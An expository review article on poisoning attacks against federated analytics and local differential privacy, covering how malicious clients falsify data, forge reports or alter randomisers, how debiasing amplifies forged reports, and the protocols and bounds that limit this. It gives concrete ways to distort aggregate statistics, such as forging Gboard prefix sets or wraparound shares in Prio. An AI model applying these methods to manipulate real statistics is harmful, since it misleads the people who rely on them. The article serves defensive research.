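# Poisoning federated analytics: how clients that falsify their local computation distort the result

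## What does a client do in federated analytics, and what can a malicious one change?

Federated analytics computes statistics over data that stay where they are, such as on millions of phones or in the databases of a few hospitals or banks. A central server sends a query to each participant, called a client. The client computes an answer on its own data and returns only that answer, called its report. The server then combines the reports into a statistic that describes all the data together, such as an average or a list of the most common items.

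This protects the clients' data, but the server must rely on computations it neither performs nor observes. A client that wants to distort the statistic can lie about its data, or it can skip the prescribed computation and send any report it chooses. Researchers call both poisoning, although they differ greatly in how far they can move the result.

### Federated analytics and federated learning

The term "federated analytics" comes from Google, where Ramage and Mazzocchi (2020), in *Federated Analytics*, defined it as applying data-science methods to raw data stored locally on users' devices, with only aggregated results reaching the company's engineers. The practice grew out of federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a machine-learning model. Each device improves the model on its own data and uploads the improvement, but not the data. Engineers working on Gboard, Google's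 phone keyboard, wanted to know how well such a model predicted the next word in real typing, so they reused the federated learning system without the training step. Phones downloaded a candidate model, scored its predictions against what their owners had typed, and uploaded the score.

A later use, unrelated to training, was in Now Playing, a feature of Google's Pixel phones that recognises music in the room from a database of songs on the phone. Google wanted to know which songs in each regional database the phones recognised most often. According to Ramage and Mazzocchi, the server invites several hundred idle, charging phones into a round, each phone computes recognition rates from its own history, and encryption lets the server read only the total. Google revised the databases accordingly, and song recognition rose by 5 per cent across all Pixel phones.

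There is no sharp line between federated analytics and federated learning. *Federated Analytics*, a survey by Elkordy, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2023), points out that federated learning can be written as a single very complicated query, and that every round of it ends with the simplest query, the sum of the clients' vectors. The survey defines federated analytics broadly enough to include federated learning, but the rest of it covers only questions that would need no optimisation if all the data were in one place, such as the mean, the median, the most frequent items (heavy hitters) or the overlap between two companies' customer lists.

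### One query, from the phone to the published list

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google looked for words that users of American English type but the keyboard's dictionary lacks. Nobody can list every possible string in advance, so the system builds words one character at a time. This works because every prefix of a common word is also common. The server runs fifteen rounds, adds the words it has found to the known vocabulary, then runs fifteen more to look for others. Each round uses phones that have not yet taken part. If earlier rounds have established COV as a common prefix, a phone whose owner typed COVID-19 contributes only COVI in the next round.

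Within one round, the phone does the following.

1. It selects its data: words that its owner typed over the past sixty days, minus those already in the vocabulary.
2. It computes which of these words start with a prefix on the server's current list, and cuts each match to one character beyond that prefix.
3. It caps its contribution at sixty items, choosing among them if there are more and padding with a dummy item if there are fewer.
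4. It encodes each item as a position in the list of candidates. With up to 10,000 prefixes on the server's list and 100 possible next characters, there are up to a million candidates.
5. It randomises. In place of each true item the phone puts a random set of candidates, which may or may not include the true one. Under the published settings the formula gives sets of 46, and the true item belongs to its set about half the time.
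6. It adds up the sets into one long vector of votes and sends the vector, in encrypted form if the system uses secure aggregation, a kind of cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the reports.

Sun and colleagues also allow a simpler option, in which the server receives the individual vectors but stores only their sum. Either way, the server adds up the votes, keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring prefixes for the next round, and adds any that end with an end-of-word mark to its list of discoveries. The noise is spread evenly across all candidates, so ranking them requires no correction. A server that wants actual frequencies must rescale the noisy totals before publishing so that the estimates are correct on average, a step usually called debiasing.

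The production run used 15 million phones and found words such as *dragonborn* and *srry*. Together, the words it found covered 16.8 per cent of the out-of-vocabulary words that a test population typed.

Google has since moved some of these steps off the phone. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a version in which phones encrypt their candidate words and upload them, and the server limits each phone's contribution, counts the words and adds the noise. The server does this inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas that can prove to others which program they are running. By October 2025, Google was using the same technique to study how people use generative AI features on their devices (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). A malicious phone has fewer steps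 to tamper with in this design, but it still decides which words to upload. In the checks that Van Overveldt and Ramage describe, phones verify the server's program before they upload data, but the server does not verify the phones.

### Noise on the client

The randomising step in the 2024 system provides local differential privacy, usually shortened to LDP. It guarantees that each report, taken alone, reveals little about the client's data, so that the client need not trust the server. Formally, a randomiser (the client's procedure for turning a true value into a noisy report) satisfies LDP with privacy parameter ε if, for any two true values v and v′ and any report y,

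Pr[report y, given v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[report y, given v′].

A small ε forces the two probabilities close together, which means more noise and more privacy.

The oldest such procedure, Warner's randomised response of 1965, handles yes/no questions. Each client gives its true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. When ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), the client tells the truth three times in four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a client whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no.

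Suppose 300 of 1,000 clients have the true answer yes. On average, 225 of them will report yes, as will 175 of the 700 whose true answer is no, for a total of 400, or 40 per cent. The server can correct this overestimate because the probabilities are known. It subtracts 25 per cent, the share of clients expected to report yes if every true answer were no, and divides by the difference between the two probabilities: (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30.

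The same method works for longer lists of items. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) estimates an item's share as (s − q)/(p − q), where s is the share of reports that count towards the item, p is the chance that a report counts towards the item its sender holds, and q is the chance that it counts towards a given item its sender does not hold. Dividing by p − q amplifies forged reports as much as honest ones, which gives output poisoning its extra effect.

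The amount of noise at a given ε depends on the number of possible answers. At Gboard's setting of ε = 10, randomised response would flip a yes/no answer about once in 22,000 reports. With a million candidate prefixes and the same ε, the set a client reports omits the true prefix about half the time.

Client-side noise is one of several ways to keep the server from reading individual answers. In secure aggregation, the clients mask their reports with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the reports up. In the shuffle model, an intermediary mixes the reports so the server cannot tell who sent which. Real systems combine these methods.

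### Who attacks, with what knowledge, and to what end

Studies of poisoning assume that malicious clients are either fake or compromised. Cao and colleagues let the attacker add m fake clients, which have no real users behind them, to n genuine ones. They consider this realistic because accounts on large web services are cheap to buy. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, instead let the attacker compromise m of the n existing clients by taking control of real participants' devices or software. The two assumptions give the attacker slightly different shares of the reports. Fifty fake clients beside 1,000 honest ones send 4.8 per cent of the reports, while fifty compromised clients out of 1,000 send 5 per cent and also replace fifty honest answers. For most purposes, the two assumptions lead to the same attacks.

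The attacker coordinates the clients it controls. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025), which deals with questions such as how many people fall within an age band, describes an attacker who makes one plan for the whole batch and gives each fake client its own report to send. The server does not know which clients are malicious. The attacker cannot change honest clients' reports or the server's program.

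We also have to assume that the attacker knows the protocol, because encoding and randomising happen on the client, and anyone who controls a client can read the code. This includes the value of ε, the list of possible items, the format of a valid report and how the server will count each report. In some protocols, all clients share a public random string. Cheu and colleagues note that an attacker who chooses which clients to corrupt after seeing this string may do better than one who chooses beforehand, and some of their guarantees hold only if the choice is made beforehand.

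The server can reject very little of what clients send, as Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021) explain in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*. It can throw out a report that has no valid form, such as a "maybe" in a yes/no survey. But it has to accept a false "yes", because it can't tell whether the client is dishonest. The randomness that gives honest clients deniability also makes those whose true answer is no send "yes" a quarter of the time.

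Attackers in this literature have one of two goals. Cao and colleagues study an attacker who wants to promote chosen items, either by raising their estimated frequency or by pushing them into the list of heavy hitters. Their examples are a phishing page that passes for a popular browser homepage and a malicious app that looks widely used. They measure success by the gain, which is the rise in the estimated frequency of the chosen items. Cheu and colleagues study an attacker who wants the statistic as a whole to be as wrong as possible. For frequencies, they measure this by adding up the errors over all items. Cao and colleagues note that this total error gives only a loose upper bound on the gain, so a theorem about total error is of little use for predicting how far an attacker can raise the estimate for one particular item.

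### Three places to interfere

An honest client applies the whole prescribed procedure R, including encoding and randomising, to its true data x and sends the result, R(x). A malicious client can depart from this in three ways.

Input poisoning replaces the data and leaves the procedure alone, so the client sends R(x′) for some false x′. For example, someone who wants an invented word in the keyboard's dictionary can type it repeatedly on a hundred phones and let their unmodified software process it. The randomiser treats false data the same way as true data. In the Gboard algorithm, it drops each prefix of the invented word from its set about half the time and fills the other places at random. Shuai, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonCatcher* that an attacker can falsify a factory sensor's reading without touching the software, by changing the conditions around the sensor or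 by using electromagnetic interference.

In output poisoning, the client sends a report y of the attacker's choosing, and R either never runs or has its result overwritten. On a phone with a modified keyboard app, the attacker can choose all 46 prefixes in a set. The attacker always includes the wanted prefix and can fill the remaining places with other prefixes to promote. The set has the right size and contains only valid candidates. Kato and colleagues regard this as the natural threat because, they argue, an attacker with full control of a device has no reason to leave its software alone and lie only about the input.

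In rule poisoning, the client runs an altered algorithm R′ on its true data x and sends R′(x). Shuai and colleagues proposed the category for industrial sensors, where a tampered firmware update or an insecure remote configuration can alter many devices at once. The three kinds of change they list are a different privacy parameter, noise biased in one direction, and a different encoding of the data.

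To see how lopsided noise works, suppose a tampered update to the yes/no survey makes clients keep a true "yes" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.75, and turn a "no" into a "yes" with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25. If all 1,000 clients installed it, the server would receive 240 + 280 = 520 yes reports on average. It would debias them with the old probabilities and publish 54 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent. The altered randomiser still satisfies LDP at ε = ln 3, since neither report is more than three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. An auditor who checked only the privacy guarantee would pass it, which is the kind of stealth Shuai and colleagues have in mind.

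Rule poisoning adds no power over a single report, because an output poisoner could directly send anything R′ might produce. *PEEL* (Shuai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, defines the three categories by the step each one alters, then puts output and rule poisoning into a single mathematical model, as changes to the report the server receives. In practice, though, an output poisoner has to supply every report, while a poisoned rule keeps biasing reports for as long as the device runs it, and those reports still vary with real data as honest ones would.

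### What the papers call it

Papers on "data poisoning" in LDP are mostly about clients who forge reports rather than clients who lie about their data, although in machine learning the term usually means tampering with the examples from which a model learns. Cao and colleagues use "data poisoning" in their title, but their main attack sends crafted reports that never pass through the randomiser. The 2025 paper on range queries also has the phrase in its title, but its stated main focus is output poisoning. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a data poisoning attack on averages and variances, but the attack injects fake values after the point where the randomiser would have acted. Cheu and colleagues explain that their attacks can be seen as data poisoning if the "data" are the messages.

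Most of these papers use input poisoning only as a weak baseline to compare with forged reports. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025), for instance, calls it a "baseline attack" when a client follows the protocol honestly but on false data. The terms correspond as follows.

| Work | False data, honest computation | Chosen report |
|---|---|---|
| Cheu and colleagues | input manipulation | manipulation attack |
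| Cao and colleagues | random item attack | random perturbed-value attack; maximal gain attack |
| Kato and colleagues | input-manipulation | output-manipulation |
| Li and colleagues | baseline attack | output poisoning attack |
| *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* | baseline attack | maximal gain attack and its variants |

The row for Cao and colleagues follows Kato and colleagues' reading. *PoisonCatcher* swaps the two random attacks, which looks like a mistake because in the random item attack the malicious client picks a target item, then encodes and randomises it as the protocol prescribes.

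### Why the evidence sits under another heading

Surveys of federated analytics contain little about poisoning. Elkordy and colleagues cover it in part of a short section on system failures. They write that some parties may "alter their data or responses" to degrade the result or steer it towards a chosen one, a phrase that covers both input and output poisoning without distinguishing them. They observe that secure aggregation and similar protections make such behaviour harder to detect. The usual remedies from machine learning filter out anomalous data, but they require the server to have some of the clients' data or a comparable sample, which federated analytics is meant to avoid. Elkordy and colleagues leave robustness as an open problem.

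*A Survey on Federated Analytics* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024; since revised) is longer, but its discussion of open issues is even briefer. It lists "Robust FA under adversaries" among the practical challenges, alongside uneven computing power and the pricing of participation, in a part of the field it describes as largely unexplored.

Researchers have studied this kind of poisoning, but they describe their work as research on local differential privacy (LDP). For counts and popularity lists, the two fields study nearly the same problems. Cheu and colleagues' running example is a server that estimates how often people type each word, which is nearly what Google wanted to measure with Gboard. Cao and colleagues consider browser homepages and popular emojis, which Google and Apple have collected under LDP. Sun and colleagues describe their system as both federated analytics and LDP in the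 same abstract.

The theorems of Cheu and colleagues fit some other systems less closely. They cover protocols in which every client sends its message without any back-and-forth. Gboard's word discovery proceeds in rounds, and the candidates in each round depend on the votes in the previous one. Now Playing, as Google described it in 2020, relied on secure aggregation over hundreds of phones rather than client-side noise, so results about randomisers do not directly apply to it.

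## Why does a false report do more damage than false data?

If a client lies about its data but computes honestly, the server still gets a correct statistic for a dataset with one false entry. If m of n clients do this, they control m/n of the data and can shift the result by roughly that share. Cheu and colleagues treat this shift as the baseline for every other attack because it is possible against any protocol, private or not.

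A client that falsifies its report can do more damage than one that only falsifies its data. It can send a value that no honest client could produce, cast several votes where the protocol allows one, or leave out noise that the server later corrects for. Checks on each report can stop impossible values and extra votes. Missing noise is much harder to detect because an honest client might have sent the same report.

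### Values no honest client could produce

Suppose 100,000 phones report their owners' screen time for one day and the server publishes the average, which is 240 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an owner who claims the maximum raises the average by 0.012 minutes, less than a second. A phone that reports a billion minutes raises the average by 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days.

A server that can read individual reports can reject an out-of-range value with a simple check, but in many private systems the server cannot read them. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a basic scheme for counting how many phones have a certain app. Each phone holds a 1 if the app is installed and a 0 if not. It splits this number into random-looking shares that add up to it modulo a large prime, and sends one share to each of several servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and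 the servers then combine their totals. No server learns any phone's number, so none can check that it is a 0 or a 1.

A phone whose shares add up to 5,000 casts 5,000 votes for the app. Because arithmetic modulo a prime p wraps around, shares that add up to p − 5,000 remove 5,000 votes. A phone that submits a random number makes the whole count random. As Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh point out, an app's developer has a good reason to cheat like this if the store's home page shows popular apps.

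A report can also be impossible because its numbers contradict each other, even if each one is within range. To compute a variance, Prio's clients send a value and its square, and the servers subtract the square of the average value from the average square. If 1,000 cars all drive at 100 km/h, the true variance is zero. In a system that accepts speeds from 0 to 200, one car that lies about its speed but squares it correctly can raise the variance to about 10. If it instead sends a speed of 0 and a square of 40,000, the variance comes out at about 50. A speed of 200 with a square of 0 gives about −30, though a variance can't be negative. Prio therefore also checks that the second number is the square of the first.

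Taking a median instead of a mean is the usual protection against extreme values, but it is difficult in such a system. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh show that if the servers only add up encoded reports, and the values can be as large as the number of clients, then computing an exact median requires the length of each report to grow almost in proportion to that number.

### Several votes in one report

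To count how many clients hold each item on a list, a system can have every client send a row of numbers, with a 1 at its own item and 0 everywhere else. The server adds up the rows. A malicious client can put a 1 at ten items, or at all of them, and every entry will still be a permitted value.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 clients want to promote ten items. If they lie only about their data, each client still casts one vote, so splitting the votes evenly gives each item 0.1 percentage points. If they falsify their reports instead, each client can mark all ten items, and every item gains a full percentage point. A client can also push an item down by marking every item except that one, which lowers it by one vote relative to each of the others.

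For this kind of count, Prio checks that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to one. A protocol that lets clients contribute several items must instead check that each client stays within the maximum number. In Gboard's word discovery, the phone cuts its own contribution to sixty items, so a modified app could send more unless the server also enforces the limit.

In some protocols, client-side noise adds marks to honest reports as well, so the server has to accept reports with many marks and cannot reject a report for having more than one.

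### Amplification by debiasing

Under local differential privacy, an attacker can gain extra influence with a valid report. The simplest case is a yes/no survey with randomised response, where the server's estimate is again (s − q)/(p − q), with p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and q = 1 − p = 1/(e^ε + 1).

Since s, the share of "yes" reports, is an average over all N clients, the estimate is a sum of N separate contributions:

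- A "yes" report adds (1 − q)/(p − q) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1), divided by N.
- A "no" report adds −q/(p − q) = −1/(e^ε − 1), divided by N.

At ε = ln 3, honest clients send their true answer three times in four, and a reported "yes" counts as 1.5 and a "no" as −0.5. Before the division by N, an honest client whose true answer is yes adds 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and one whose true answer is no adds 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. Counting a "yes" as 1.5 does not bias the result when clients are honest, because the randomiser flips a quarter of their answers on average.

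A client that falsely answers "yes" and then runs the randomiser looks the same as a client whose true answer is yes, so it adds 1/N to the estimate on average. A client that always sends "yes" adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) times 1/N, because it never sends the "no" reports that would lower its average. For small ε this factor is close to 1/ε + 1/2, so halving ε nearly doubles it.

If 1,000 of 100,000 clients are malicious and 10 per cent of the honest ones hold the item in question, the honest clients contribute 9,900 to the estimated count on average. If the malicious clients lie only about their data, they add 1,000, and the server publishes 10.9 per cent. If they always send "yes", each of them counts as 2.54 clients at ε = 0.5, and the estimate rises to about 12.4 per cent. At ε = 0.1 each counts as 10.5, and the estimate is 20.4 per cent. At ε = 4, which gives much weaker privacy, the estimate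 is 10.92 per cent, barely higher than with false data.

These figures are averages, and the noise from honest clients is also large. At ε = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points, which would hide the 0.9-point shift from false data but not the 10.4-point shift from false reports. Surveying ten million clients reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3 points, but false reports from 1 per cent of them still shift the estimate by 10.4 points.

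Cheu and colleagues explain that noise makes each report almost independent of the client's data, so even a big change in the data changes the reports only slightly. To measure the data at all, the server has to react strongly to slight changes in the reports, and an attacker can make those changes directly. Cheu and colleagues also prove that non-interactive LDP protocols in general share this weakness. Cao and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and privacy, in which lowering ε makes honest reports noisier but leaves the attacker's reports unchanged.

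Debiasing amplifies the effect of a false report. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call randomised response robust because no phone can change the final sum by more than one, but that is true only before debiasing. In one of their examples, a million phones flip their answers with probability 0.49, and 1 per cent of them have a sensitive app. The server then expects 490,200 "yes" reports, compared with 490,000 if no phone had the app. The 10,000 real installations add only 200 "yes" reports, so an attacker who changes 200 reports from "no" to "yes" doubles the estimate, from 1 to 2 per cent.

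The attacker keeps its advantage even if the server never debiases. Gboard's word discovery ranked prefixes by their raw votes, and honest phones left out their true prefix about half the time, so a modified phone that always includes a prefix counts as much as about two honest ones. A forged set can fill all 46 of its places this way, so it adds as much support as about ninety honest sets that each support a single prefix.

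### How much one report weighs on a longer list

Most popularity surveys offer more than two answers. k-ary randomised response (kRR) extends the yes/no method to a list of d items. The client reports its true item with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1) and each of the other items with probability q = 1/(e^ε + d − 1). Dividing 1 − q by p − q, as before, gives the weight of one report, meaning the number of honest votes it is worth to the item it names:

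(d − 2 + e^ε)/(e^ε − 1).

For d = 100 and ε = 1, honest reports contain very little information. A client sends its true item only 2.7 per cent of the time, and any particular other item 1.0 per cent of the time. If none of 100,000 clients held an item, the server would still expect 983 reports naming it. If all of them held it, the server would expect 2,672. Randomisation therefore compresses a range of 100,000 clients into a range of 1,689 reports. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) describes debiasing as undoing this compression. The server stretches the 1,689 reports back to 100,000 clients, so each additional report adds about 59 clients to the estimate.

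If 1,000 of the 100,000 clients are malicious, they can raise the estimate for an item held by 10 per cent of the honest clients to 68.5 per cent. A jump that large might arouse suspicion, but even 50 malicious clients can add almost 3 points. The total doesn't reveal the attack, because every forged report also takes 0.58 votes from each of the other 99 items, so the 100 estimates still add up to exactly 100 per cent. Some of the other estimates may turn negative, but the noise alone, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points per item, often causes that too.

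A kRR report carries more weight when the list of items is longer. Wang and colleagues give an example with 65,536 items and e^ε = 49 (ε of about 3.9), where only about 0.075 per cent of reports contain the client's true item. By the formula above, one forged report then counts as much as 1,366 honest votes, even though the privacy setting is fairly loose.

Wang and colleagues designed optimised unary encoding (OUE) for long lists. *MTSP-LDP* (2025), a paper on publishing statistics from data streams, still calls it widely used. The client starts with a row of d positions, one for each item on the list, and marks only its own item. It then randomises each position separately, keeping the true mark with probability p = 1/2 and marking each empty position with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1).

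The privacy guarantee fixes only the combination p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q) = e^ε, so the designer can choose any p and q that satisfy it. A long row has one true mark and many empty positions, so nearly all the error comes from false marks. Wang and colleagues therefore accept losing the true mark half the time in order to keep false marks rare. With this choice, the noise no longer grows with the length of the list. At ε = 1, kRR is more accurate only for lists of up to ten items.

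One mark in a forged OUE report has a weight of

2e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

which is about 3.2 at ε = 1, however long the list. An honest report on 100 items contains 27 marks on average at this setting. An attacker can therefore mark ten chosen items and seventeen random ones, and the number of marks will look normal. The ten chosen items together receive about 32 honest votes from one report. Even a client that fills in the whole row by tossing coins gives every item a full vote on average, because an honest holder's own mark is a coin toss too.

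The following table gives the weight of one forged report for a list of 100 items, with the yes/no survey for comparison.

| ε | Yes/no survey | kRR, one item | OUE, one item | OUE, ten items together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 942 | 21 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 154 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 59 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 |

In the yes/no survey and in kRR, the advantage almost disappears once ε is large enough. In OUE it never falls below two votes per marked item, because honest clients who hold an item omit its mark half the time at any ε. The bottom two figures for ten items are somewhat theoretical, because a server that counted marks would notice ten. An honest report has about two marks at ε = 4 and usually one or none at ε = 10. At ε = 1, the noise both hides the extra votes and amplifies them.

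With a list of 100 items, OUE is much safer than kRR against an attacker who promotes one item, but this advantage shrinks and eventually reverses as the attacker promotes more. A kRR report can name only one item, and it takes votes from the attacker's other targets. At ε = 1, one report adds about 53 votes to the combined total of ten targets under kRR and 32 under OUE. With twenty targets, it adds about 48 under kRR and 63 under OUE. Cao and colleagues show that, for r targets among d items, OUE is more secure than kRR if d > (2r − 1)(e^ε − 1) + 3r.

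Other methods in which clients send one noisy answer per item are also vulnerable. Cheu and colleagues calculate that if clients apply randomised response to every item separately, m malicious clients out of n can cause a total error of about md/(εn). The error is proportional to the number of items, d, and also grows with the noise, which increases as the privacy parameter ε gets smaller.

### When a false report gains nothing

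A forged report can do no more damage than false data if the client adds no noise and the server accepts only reports that an honest client could have sent. Each accepted report is then the correct encoding of some permitted value, and an attacker could have produced it by feeding that value to unmodified software. Every output poisoning attack therefore has an equivalent input poisoning attack.

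Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh define robustness to mean that malicious clients can affect the output only by misreporting their data. Kato and colleagues adopt the same goal for local differential privacy, calling a protocol secure if clients can cheat only by lying about their input. For a plain sum, the server has to check that numbers are in range, that related numbers agree, and that each client has cast the right number of votes. If the server cannot read the reports, the clients must attach cryptographic proofs of these properties.

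In the screen-time example, 1,000 malicious phones out of 100,000 could then raise the average from 240 minutes to at most 252. In the survey where 10 per cent of honest clients hold the item, the malicious phones could raise the result to at most 10.9 per cent, whether they lied about their data or wrote their own reports.

A system of this kind can still add noise for privacy, as long as clients do not control the noise. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) describes protocols in which clients send their true items, encrypted, to an intermediary called the shuffler. The shuffler discards each report with a fixed probability, adds a random number of dummy reports for every item and mixes them all. The server then corrects for the discarded and dummy reports. If the shuffler discards half the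 reports, each surviving one counts double. But it also discards half of the malicious reports, so a malicious client still adds only one vote on average. Rescaling amplifies an attack only if the attacker can avoid the noise. Murakami and colleagues prove that the robustness of their protocols does not depend on the privacy parameter ε.

Their approach requires trusting the shuffler to follow the protocol and keep the unmixed reports from the server. For this reason, the same group runs the shuffler inside a trusted execution environment in a later paper, *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026).

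False data can still do serious harm if the attacker has enough clients. Murakami and colleagues cite estimates that 11 to 20 per cent of users on X (formerly Twitter) are fake, and as many as 43 per cent during elections. If 15 per cent of a survey's clients were fake and all claimed to hold the same rare item, they would raise the item's estimated frequency to about 15 per cent without forging any reports.

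For some statistics, one client's false data can do as much damage as a forged report. Suppose a server publishes the highest speed among all cars and the permitted range ends at 200 km/h. One car that falsely claims 200 km/h sets the result to that limit, and a forged report cannot raise it further.

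## Can a better protocol remove the advantage?

With 100 items and ε = 1, a forged report counts as much as 59 honest votes under kRR but only about 3 under OUE. But Cheu and colleagues proved that no randomiser can remove the attacker's advantage altogether if clients add the noise themselves and send their reports without back-and-forth with the server. For every statistic they studied, the damage from forged reports grows as ε shrinks. The choice of protocol still matters, because some popular protocols are far more vulnerable than necessary.

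### Different data, same reports

Because of the noise, populations with very different data can send similar reports. Cheu and colleagues use this to construct pairs of populations, one honest and one under attack, that the server cannot tell apart. The server must therefore publish the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose a million clients answer a yes/no question through randomised response at ε = 0.1, and the true answer is yes for half of them. An attacker compromises 10,000 clients at random and makes each of them send "yes". The 990,000 honest clients send 495,000 yes reports on average, so the server receives about 505,000. An honest population in which the true answer is yes for 60 per cent would also send about 505,000, and the standard deviation is about 500 in both cases. If the 10,000 clients had lied about their data but still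 randomised their answers, the reports would have looked like those from a population with 50.5 per cent yes.

No calculation on these reports can tell the two populations apart, even with the outlier-resistant methods of robust statistics. The server would need outside knowledge, such as a trustworthy earlier survey that put the figure near 50 per cent.

The argument covers every LDP randomiser for yes/no data. Cheu and colleagues rely on an earlier result that any such randomiser is equivalent to randomised response followed by a processing step that uses only the randomised answer. A malicious client can skip the randomised response, feed "yes" into the second step and send the output. A more elaborate report format doesn't help, because it gives the server no more information than randomised yes/no answers would.

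For a yes/no average, m malicious clients out of n can cause an error of m/(εn), ignoring a constant factor, compared with m/n if they only falsify their data. In the journal version of their paper, Cheu and colleagues put the unavoidable error at (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · m/(2n), which is within a factor of four of their proven upper limit on the error an attacker can cause in randomised response. They conjecture that randomised response is exactly optimal.

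The formal theorem assumes at least 931 clients, of whom at most one in eight are malicious. It guarantees only that an error of this size occurs with probability at least 1/78 in one of the two populations. This probability is a worst-case figure from a general proof. In the example above, the two populations produce such similar reports that a server that gets one right will almost always get the other wrong.

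### Why long lists are worse

An attacker that wants to distort the frequencies as a whole gains a further factor of about √d on a list of d items. To prove this, Cheu and colleagues split the list at random into two halves and consider only whether a client's item is in the first half. An LDP report reveals little about which item a client holds. It usually reveals even less about which half the item is in, because the differences between individual items mostly cancel out.

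For example, in kRR with 100 items and ε = 1, a client that holds a particular item is 2.7 times as likely to report it as a client that does not. But a client that holds a random item from H is only 3.4 per cent more likely to report any given item in H than a client that holds a random item from the other half.

Cheu and colleagues prove that, for any randomiser and most choices of H, membership in H has an effective privacy parameter of at most about ε/√d. The server's information about membership is in effect far noisier than ε suggests. Replacing ε with ε/√d in the earlier bound gives an error of order m√d/(εn). In this case, all items are equally common in the attacked population, and the server cannot distinguish it from an honest population in which the items in H are more common.

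The error here is the total over all items, which can't exceed 2. Once an attack can cause an error of that order, no protocol can guarantee a useful answer. The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which this happens. For the frequencies of d items, it is about ε/√d. With 100 items, that is about 10 per cent of clients at ε = 1 and 1 per cent at ε = 0.1. With 10,000 items and ε = 0.1, it is about 0.1 per cent. These figures are rough because they ignore constants and logarithms.

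A much smaller attack can still double the error. Even when all clients are honest, the best LDP protocols have a total error of about d/(ε√n), and about √(nd) malicious clients can add the same amount. With n = 1,000,000 and d = 100, that is 10,000 clients, or 1 per cent. At ε = 1, the noise and the attack would each contribute a total error of about 0.1. If the same clients only falsified their data, they would contribute about 0.01. With 100 million clients the noise is smaller, and 0.1 per cent of them would be enough to match it. These figures also ignore constants and logarithms, so the true number of malicious clients needed could be several times higher or lower.

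### Other statistics

Cheu and colleagues apply the same two attacks to several other tasks. In the table, "statistical queries" means d separate questions about each client's data, such as whether the owner uses each of d features. Gradients are the vectors that devices compute to improve a model in federated learning. A uniformity test checks whether all items are equally common. The formulas omit constants and logarithms and assume ε is around 1 or smaller. The last column gives the number of malicious clients needed to distort the result as much as the honest noise does when n = 1,000,000 and d = 100.

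| Statistic | Measure of error | Honest error | Error from m malicious clients | Breakdown point | Clients needed to match the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no average | Error in the average | 1/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε | 1,000 |
| Histogram | Largest error on any item | 1/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε | 1,000 |
| d statistical queries | Largest error on any query | √d/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε | 10,000 |
| Gradients | Length of the error vector | √d/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε | 10,000 |
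| Frequencies | Total error over all items | d/(ε√n) | m√d/(εn) | ε/√d | 10,000 |
| Uniformity test | Smallest detectable difference | √d/(ε√n) | m√d/(εn) | ε/√d | 1,000 |

Histograms and frequencies are the same data with different measures of error. The histogram row applies to an attacker who wants to promote a single item. It depends on the length of the list only through logarithms, so a good protocol can keep the gain from promoting one item at about m/(εn) even on a very long list. The enormous weight of a kRR report on long lists is therefore a flaw of kRR, not an inevitable result of local privacy.

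### Why equally accurate protocols differ

For each of these statistics, Cheu and colleagues identify an existing protocol that comes close to the limit. Most use a public random string to reduce each report to a single bit. The protocol for histograms and frequencies works as follows.

1. The public string gives each client a random row of d signs, each +1 or −1, with one sign for each item.
2. The client looks up the sign for its own item and sends that sign through randomised response.
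3. The server multiplies the client's whole row by the sign it received, rescales the result and averages over all clients.

A client's contribution to its own item is positive on average. Its contributions to the other items are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel out over many clients.

Now suppose each client draws its own random row and sends all d signs, either as drawn or all flipped. If every client is honest, the estimates have the same distribution as before, so they are just as accurate. But malicious clients can now choose any row, and they can all send the same one. This raises the total error to about md/(εn), which is √d times the unavoidable amount.

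In the version with public rows, a malicious client can only choose between its assigned row and the reverse of that row. The rows are random and differ between clients, so the malicious clients' effects partly cancel. With 10,000 malicious clients among a million, 100 items and ε = 1, the total error is about 0.1 with public rows and about 1 with private ones. Cheu and colleagues also found in experiments that two protocols with the same error when every client was honest had very different errors under attack.

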